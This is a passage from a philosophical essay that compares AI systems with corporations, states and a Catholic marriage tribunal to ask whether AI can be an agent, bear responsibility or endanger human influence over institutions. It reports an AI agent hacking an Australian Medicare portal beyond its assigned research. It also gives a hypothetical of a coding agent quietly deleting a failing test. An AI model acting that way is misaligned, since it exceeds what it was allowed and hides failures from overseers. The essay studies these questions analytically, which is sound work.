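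The two proposals are closer than they first appear. Chesterman would allow corporate structures for AI systems if they proved necessary, with transparent limits on liability, and Arbel and colleagues insist on identifiable human owners. They still disagree about whether penalties should also target the AI itself. The answer depends on whether AI managers would change their behaviour to protect an A-corp's funds. Human managers do so partly because they might lose their jobs. An AI manager might do so to finish its task, but this is a prediction, since hardly anyone has tried to run AI systems this way.

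### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia shows whom people turned to when an AI agent did something that might have been a crime for a human. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from government emails and text messages. An internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was assigned to research medical spending. Early on 19 June 2026, after failing to access another health agency's data, it hacked a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

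OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing an inbox for tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the email about a day and a half later. The Prime Minister's office heard about the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

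Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that he called the incident "completely unacceptable" and said he had told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the same. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of the disclosure inadequate and called for "meaningful consequences for harmful conduct". In these accounts, officials criticise the company and its chief executive, and nobody proposes to punish the agent.

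People at OpenAI chose when to write to the government and which address to use, and they can answer for those choices, so much of this criticism needs no theory of responsible machines or companies. Responsibility for the break-in is harder to assign, because there is no report that anyone instructed the agent to hack anything, and its developers may not have expected it to. But they ran it without the usual safeguards and with internet access, and those decisions fall under List's designing and authorising roles.

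Several Australian AI experts called for a prosecution. When a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, Albanese did not answer directly. The word "agent" may be part of the difficulty. Australia's federal Criminal Code attributes to a company what its employees, agents and officers do within the scope of their work. If "agents" here means only agents in the legal sense, a break-in by software may not count as anyone's act.

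The A-corp proposal would help only partly here. For nearly twelve weeks, nobody in the Australian government knew whose agent had entered the portal, which is the thin identity problem. But an agent can hack a server without showing the certificate it would need to sign a contract, so investigators would need another way to trace it, perhaps through the computers it ran on.

In November the government announced plans for a regulator that could impose significant penalties. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) describes the plans as a response to the incident. The government also accepted a recommendation to consider reforming the criminal law, and one option is a "failure to prevent" offence. According to Information Age, a company responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct would be guilty if the company had not taken reasonable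 steps to prevent the harm. A court could convict the company without deciding what the model believed or wanted, or whether it was a person. But if the company had taken every reasonable step and the model had still done serious harm, nobody would be guilty, whereas List's strict liability would still make the company pay.

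## What the comparison establishes about AI systems

Writers have compared AI systems with institutions to settle whether AI believes or wants anything, and have reached very different conclusions. Some infer that machines, like institutions, can be agents. Brown infers that computer code is no more alive than canon law. Others think we already know what powerful AI will be like, because we have lived with companies and states for centuries.

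### Parity

The inference from institutions to machines goes roughly as follows:

1. Some institutions are agents because of how they are organised, whatever they consist of.
2. A machine could be organised in the same way, in the respects that matter for agency.
3. So a machine could be an agent.

List goes further and suggests that a group agent already is an AI system, one that runs on social hardware. On this view, the Holy See is an AI system that predates the computer by many centuries. List borrows the term "social software" from Rohit Parikh, who used it for procedures, such as voting systems, that people carry out much as a computer carries out a program.

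Someone could accept that a church tribunal is an agent and still doubt the first premise. Perhaps its organisation works only because its parts are people, who can already weigh evidence and give reasons. A group can outperform each of its members and still depend on their abilities. A reviewer of List's article raised a similar worry, that an organisation may respond to reasons only because its members do. List answers that what matters is whether the organisation as a whole responds to reasons, and that different mechanisms could make this happen. That is a good reason not to rule machines out, but it doesn't show that any mechanism without people would work.

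Brains are better evidence than institutions that an agent can be made of parts that are not agents themselves. List quotes Dennett's remark that a person is an assemblage of roughly a hundred trillion cells, each a "mindless mechanism". The case for machine agency therefore depends more on what we know about ourselves than on what we know about the Vatican. If realists about groups are right, institutions also show that an agent can be spread over many buildings and keep much of what it knows on paper.

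The second premise can also be challenged. Fourie reports that Barandiaran and Almendros applied the enactivist conditions for agency to current language models and concluded that the models are not agents. One condition is that a system must mark out its own boundary. The Holy See arguably does this, since it decides which departments and offices belong to it, whereas a developer decides where a model begins and ends. Most enactivists would presumably reject both as agents, because they ground agency in living things. But someone who kept only the boundary condition could consistently accept the Holy See as an agent and reject today's models. Parity shows that a machine's material doesn't disqualify it, but we still have to check how each machine is organised.

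### Choice and control

According to List, a system has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternatives to choose from and has causal control over what it does. He argues that suitably organised companies meet all three conditions and that the case for AI systems is similar. Free will in this sense requires neither consciousness nor the ability to tell right from wrong.

List argues that what is possible for a system depends on the level at which we describe it, so a computer can have alternatives even if its present state fixes its next step. Suppose a coding agent's program fails a test. The agent could repair the program or quietly delete the test. The exact state of every chip may settle which it will do, but a description of its goals and of what it knows about the program leaves both open. Similarly, the state of a woman's brain might settle how she will vote, even though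 what we would ordinarily say about her beliefs and preferences leaves her vote open. A tossed coin also has alternatives in this sense, so we have to rely heavily on the other two conditions to distinguish the agent from the coin.

An intention controls an action if the action would not have happened without the intention, and would still have happened with it in slightly different circumstances. A board's decision to sell a factory passes this test if the company would otherwise have kept the factory, and would have sold it even if another manager had handled the paperwork. Researchers can run the test directly on a coding agent because, unlike a papal election, its work can be rerun. They can start hundreds of copies from the same point, give half of them a different goal and see whether their behaviour changes.

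List does not credit a chess computer with free will, because we can explain it equally well as a device that maps each position to a move. He would credit a system with free will only if treating it as a chooser explained its behaviour clearly better than a mechanical description did. The verdict on an AI system therefore depends partly on how well we understand it. Talk of goals may be indispensable for a large model only because nobody can yet explain the model in any other way. List can answer that indispensability is only evidence of agency, and that even a complete account of someone's neurons would be a poor explanation of why she keeps her promises. But better tools for studying models could overturn that evidence. List does not claim that any current system has free will.

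Another reason to doubt that AI systems are agents is that many do nothing until somebody prompts them. List compares them to hibernating animals, whose agency is only dormant. A church court is perhaps a closer comparison, because under canon 1501 a judge cannot decide a case until somebody presents a petition, and we don't conclude that the petitioner makes the decision.

### Deflation

Brown's own argument points the other way:

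1. The code of canon law is a written set of decision-making procedures, and it is not alive.
2. The code inside a computer is also a written set of procedures.
3. So computer code is not alive.
4. So we should not think of an AI system as alive, or as understanding anything, however human it seems.

The first three steps are fine, but the fourth changes the subject from a text to a running system. A model that is answering questions or running a company's software corresponds to the Holy See as a working institution, not to the text of the Code, and Brown says that the Vatican has "quite obviously" learned from experience. On this comparison, his example supports the view that a running system can do things that its code cannot. List makes the same distinction. He says that if an AI system had free will, the free will would belong to the whole agent that the computer and software implement,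 not to the computer, just as a person has free will and her brain does not.

One could try to repair the argument with Brown's remark that in a living tradition, human beings do the living, but the repaired argument would assume its conclusion. It would be that people do whatever thinking goes on when officials apply canon law, while no people take part when a computer runs a model, so no thinking occurs. That conclusion follows only if nothing except a person can think, which is what the argument was supposed to show. Canon law is no evidence for this premise, because people are always there to do the thinking when it is applied, and the question is what happens when they are absent.

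Brown is not a consistent deflationist either. Shortly after saying that computer code is not alive, he writes of AI that "its motivations are not those of a human being", which implies that it has motivations of some kind and is therefore more than a text. He says the same about the companies and states that build AI.

Much of the argument holds in a weaker form. Running models probably aren't alive, since they have no metabolism, but we can't learn this from canon law. Brown is also right that fluent conversation is poor evidence of a humanlike inner life when the designers wanted the product to seem human. His comparison fits exactly for the constitutions that AI companies write for their models, since those documents do nothing on their own.

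He also draws a political lesson, that we can judge how frightened to be only by asking who will use AI and for what. In his image, the beasts slouching towards Bethlehem "have human riders and grooms". This is good advice about surveillance or propaganda, but it works less well when an agent breaks into a health agency's website without being told to, because asking what its users wanted then misses part of what went wrong.

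### Precedent

If companies and states are already powerful agents that are not human, they might show us what to expect:

1. Companies and states are powerful non-human agents with goals of their own.
2. People have lived with them for centuries, and know roughly how they behave and how to restrain them.
3. Advanced AI systems will resemble them in the relevant respects.
4. So we know roughly how such systems will behave and how to restrain them.

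The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers made a detailed case for the first premise in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012). He argues that companies fit a standard AI textbook's definition of an agent, which is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it, and he puts churches and governments in the same genus. A company stores some of its knowledge in databases and memos and most of it in its employees' heads, and it reasons partly through fixed business processes. Kuipers cites Apple's firing of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985 to show that a large company is a different agent from even its most powerful member. Companies that fail to protect their wealth tend to disappear, so the survivors behave as if they had a drive to survive. He doubts that companies are conscious, and concludes that they have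 no conscience because they cannot feel shame or guilt.

Kuipers thought that the risk of intelligent robots taking over was very small and that people should worry about companies instead. The idea became popular. Boing Boing (2017) reports a talk in Leipzig in which the novelist Charles Stross called corporations "slow AIs" and suggested that technology billionaires project their fears of their own businesses onto computers. The best-known version is Brown's, which responds to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "paperclip maximiser", an imagined AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which destroys civilisation by turning everything into them. Brown replies that the paperclip maximisers "already walk among us" as companies that enrich their shareholders at the expense of every other aim.

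This description of companies is exaggerated. A Michigan court did rule in 1919 that a company exists primarily for its stockholders' profit, and in 2010 a Delaware court ruled against the founders of Craigslist, who had protected their company's culture at a shareholder's expense. But Kuipers cites legal scholars who argue that directors may also consider employees, customers and the environment if they can justify this by the shareholders' long-term interests. American courts also presume that directors have acted in the company's best interests. A company that pursues only profit has usually chosen to. The law comes closest to requiring maximisation when the sale of a company has become inevitable, because the board must then get the highest price it can.

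Pursuing a goal is also different from maximising it. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* uses the term "pseudo-agents" for machines that push towards a goal without taking every opportunity to achieve it. Most companies behave this way, since their executives avoid profitable crimes for fear of prison and their staff go home at six. Even a board that cared only about selling paperclips would be unlikely to sacrifice its own members to make more. An AI system trained to complete tasks may also turn out to be a pseudo-agent. If so, Bostrom's paperclip-maximising machine is a poor description of both companies and AI, and the precedent of companies is somewhat reassuring.

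Other writers have used the comparison to dismiss worries about AI. In Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander responds to an essay by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, which described Silicon Valley's superintelligent AI as unchecked capitalism in disguise. Alexander accepts that companies and AI systems could both optimise for something other than what people value. Facebook "knows" that people enjoy friendships offline, because it consists of people who know that, but it has no incentive to act on it. He objects, however, that a resemblance between two things cannot show that one of them will never be dangerous. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, but nobody concludes that fusion power is impossible. Several readers answered that Chiang was writing about capitalism and didn't need to prove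 AI safe. That seems a fair reading of Chiang, but Alexander's point holds against anyone who finds the resemblance reassuring.

Companies are also a precedent for only one kind of superhuman ability. AISafety.info explains that Bostrom distinguishes between minds that are faster than ours, minds that think better, and collectives that achieve more by working together, and that companies come closest to the last. A company can design an airliner that no engineer could design alone, because thousands of people can work on different parts at once. It can't speed up a single chain of reasoning by adding people in this way. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, won a game against tens of thousands of people who voted on each move over the internet. We have much less experience of living with something that thinks faster or better than the cleverest people.

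People may not have learned to restrain companies, either. Kuipers thinks the laws that govern companies could be changed in principle, but that companies are now powerful enough to influence the changes. The worst outcome he foresees is that humans end up like dairy cows, in no danger of extinction but under the control of another species. He also imagines a financial company "with no humans at all, workers or even shareholders". He mentions it as one more bad possibility, but the precedent would be least useful there, because so much of what we know about companies is about companies with people in them.

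### When the parts are not people

List counts both group agents and AI systems as artificial agents, but he acknowledges an important difference between them. People *constitute* a group agent, whereas they only *cause* an AI system to exist. The Holy See's attitudes are fixed by facts about its officials, so an individualist can hope to replace each statement about the Holy See with statements about them. No such relation holds between a model and its developers. The same team, with the same intentions, could train a model twice from different random starting points and get two models that behave differently in a situation nobody anticipated.

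An individualist can't attribute an AI system's actions to its members, because it has none. "The tribunal refused the request" might mean that two of its three judges voted against it. "The model refused the request" can't mean that its developers refused it, since they may never have heard of it. Explaining the refusal by the model's internal calculations wouldn't identify someone else who refused, just as explaining a judge's vote by her neurons wouldn't show that someone else voted. The individualist must therefore say either that nobody refused the request or that the model did. List needed an impossibility theorem to show that a group's views do not simply copy its members' views. He has no such theorem for AI, and he points out that he doesn't need one, because an AI system has no members whose views it could copy.

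People inside an institution can also refuse, leak or resign. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the good institutions do depends on this. States have needed people to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices, so they have had reasons to educate them and give them political rights. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less accountable to them. Officials use discretion when they apply harsh rules, and soldiers sometimes disobey orders to shoot. Kulveit and colleagues think this constant need for willing workers may influence institutions even more than visible pressures such as voting and boycotts. They warn that it could disappear gradually as AI replaces the workers, without any machine seizing power. The Church also depends on people's willingness to donate and to become priests.

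AI models also refuse some requests, as single Claude agents did in the consultancy experiment. But a developer can train a model to stop refusing, and copies of one model will tend to refuse the same things. A clerk who resigns draws on a life outside the office, perhaps a faith, a family or the hope of another job. Kuipers hoped that companies, which have no sense of right and wrong of their own, could make use of their employees' sense of it, but this is possible only if companies employ people.

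Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in such scenarios societies slide towards disaster without serious opposition, and the only feedback makes matters worse. He cites the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door, which people can decline to walk through. This is a reasonable objection to a forecast, but a weaker one to the conditional claim that an institution loses a reason to serve people when it stops needing them. Strikes and mass resignations, which are among the main forms of opposition, also work only while somebody needs the people taking part. If Jedlička is right that people will resist, they will be in a stronger position to do so early on.

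Institutions are also slow, which gives others time to object. The revision of the Church's penal law took fourteen years, while a developer can change the behaviour of every copy of a model with one update. Institutions are also harder to copy. Kuipers notes that companies can split, merge and own one another in ways that people can't, and a founder can set up a new company in a day, but this copies only the legal form. The new company still has to find an experienced accountant, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that human expertise takes years to acquire and cannot be copied directly. An AI system that does the accountant's work can be copied with its expertise and any flaws.

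Liu takes these differences into account when he calls groups of AI agents a "partial organizational analogue". Like human organisations, these groups divide work, coordinate the parts, settle into routines, pass information across boundaries and produce joint results. But the information each agent receives and the tools it may use hold the group together, rather than trust, careers or professional identity. A reviewing agent, for example, finds faults because its prompt and permissions give it that role.

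This affects practical advice as well as philosophy. Liu simulated 8,000 tasks under seven forms of organisation and also studied real runs of language models. Arrangements that imitated human teams often did worse when they added handovers, where information got lost, or discussions among agents that made the same mistakes. Agents that worked from a shared record did better. Much of the evidence is from simulations, so the size of the effect in real offices is uncertain. Still, it suggests that we should be careful about organising AI agents as a committee just because committees have served people well.

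### A tribunal without people

*Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, the Institute for Ethics in AI's announcement of a 2025 workshop in Oxford, raises the question of whether AI systems could be members of group agents. In an invented case, Elena asks a diocesan tribunal to declare her marriage to Paolo invalid because he never meant to stay. Under canon 1620, a sentence is null if the person who gave it had no power to judge in that tribunal, so a machine could not decide the case today. Suppose a future pope changes the law, and the diocese replaces the tribunal's staff, one role at a time, with copies of a single model.

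Suppose an AI system first replaces the notary, who records the testimony and certifies the documents. This changes almost nothing, whichever view one holds of institutions. For a realist about group agents, the tribunal still has an accurate record that guides its decisions. For an individualist, the judges know what they knew before and have a better tool for keeping records. Those who regard both institutions and AI as social technologies will see one way of storing information replace another.

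Next, a model replaces the auditor, who questions the couple and their witnesses. Paolo's brother mentions that Paolo kept renting a flat in another city, and the model responds with a question about why. No person at the tribunal yet knows about the flat. The realist can still say that the tribunal has learned something and acted on it. An individualist could have said that a human auditor had learned it, but must now say that nobody at the tribunal knew about the flat until a judge read the transcript. He must also explain an intelligent question without mentioning anybody's reason for asking it. Someone who holds the social-technology view will worry about what the transcript omits, such as the brother's long silence before he answered.

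Then a model takes over as defender of the bond, whose duty is to present every reasonable argument for the marriage. An individualist who follows Velasquez will say that the model only behaves as if it wanted the marriage to stand. But a human defender may also privately agree with Elena and argue against her because it is his job, so the change is smaller than it seems. For the realist, the tribunal still pursues its goal of testing her claim. On the social-technology view, a model trained on thousands of old arguments now supplies the standard ones, and may miss whatever is unusual about this marriage. Holders of all three views should notice a practical loss, because a human defender who found out that a judge was taking bribes could go to the bishop or to a newspaper.

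Suppose the diocese now replaces the three judges one at a time with machines. After the first replacement, two people can still outvote the machine. After the second, the remaining human judge can't, and "most of the judges were convinced" no longer describes a majority of people. She can still insist that the court of appeal see her dissent, as canon 1609 allows. Once she is replaced too, nobody on the panel can have the moral certainty that canon 1608 requires, if the Catholic account of understanding is right. The tribunal would then issue documents in the form of judgments without judging. A functionalist could reply that a model has something close enough to certainty if its confidence depends on the evidence and determines how it rules.

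The last replacement on the panel is also a problem for the realist. A panel of people can reach a verdict that most of its members would reject, which was one of the best reasons for thinking that its views were not just theirs. Three copies that always agree can't reach such a verdict, so the panel's view is simply the model's view, much as the Holy See's view is sometimes just the pope's. If the copies' outputs vary by chance, a vote may correct a random slip but not a mistake they all share. Liu also warns that agents in discussion can "manufacture consensus". For someone who sees a court as a way to combine separate judgements, the panel has lost its purpose because it has only one judgement.

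Last, a model replaces the judicial vicar, the priest who runs the tribunal for the bishop. In law it could remain the same tribunal, just as Arbel and colleagues say that a company persists "even if every part of it is replaced". An individualist can still explain why its rulings bind Elena, since the bishop and other Catholics accept an arrangement that makes them binding. But he can no longer use anyone's beliefs to explain how it reached a particular ruling. The realist can still find an agent there, though it may be more accurate to describe it as a model that issues rulings in the tribunal's name. On the social-technology view, what remains is a machine for applying the experience of past courts to new cases. It was always doubtful that the tribunal itself could feel anything. The people who worked there could feel sorry for Elena, but now nobody there can unless the models have feelings.

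Suppose the tribunal mistakenly rejects Elena's petition. On List's account of responsibility, the bishop authorised the system and the developer designed it, but no person knowingly made this decision. Punishing the model may achieve nothing because, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes, AI systems do not yet have bodies or human feelings that a penalty could affect. Elena can appeal to the Roman Rota, where human judges could read the transcript, wonder about the flat and ask the brother why he was silent for so long. But if the Rota has replaced its judges with the same model, another copy will decide her appeal and will probably miss whatever the first three missed.
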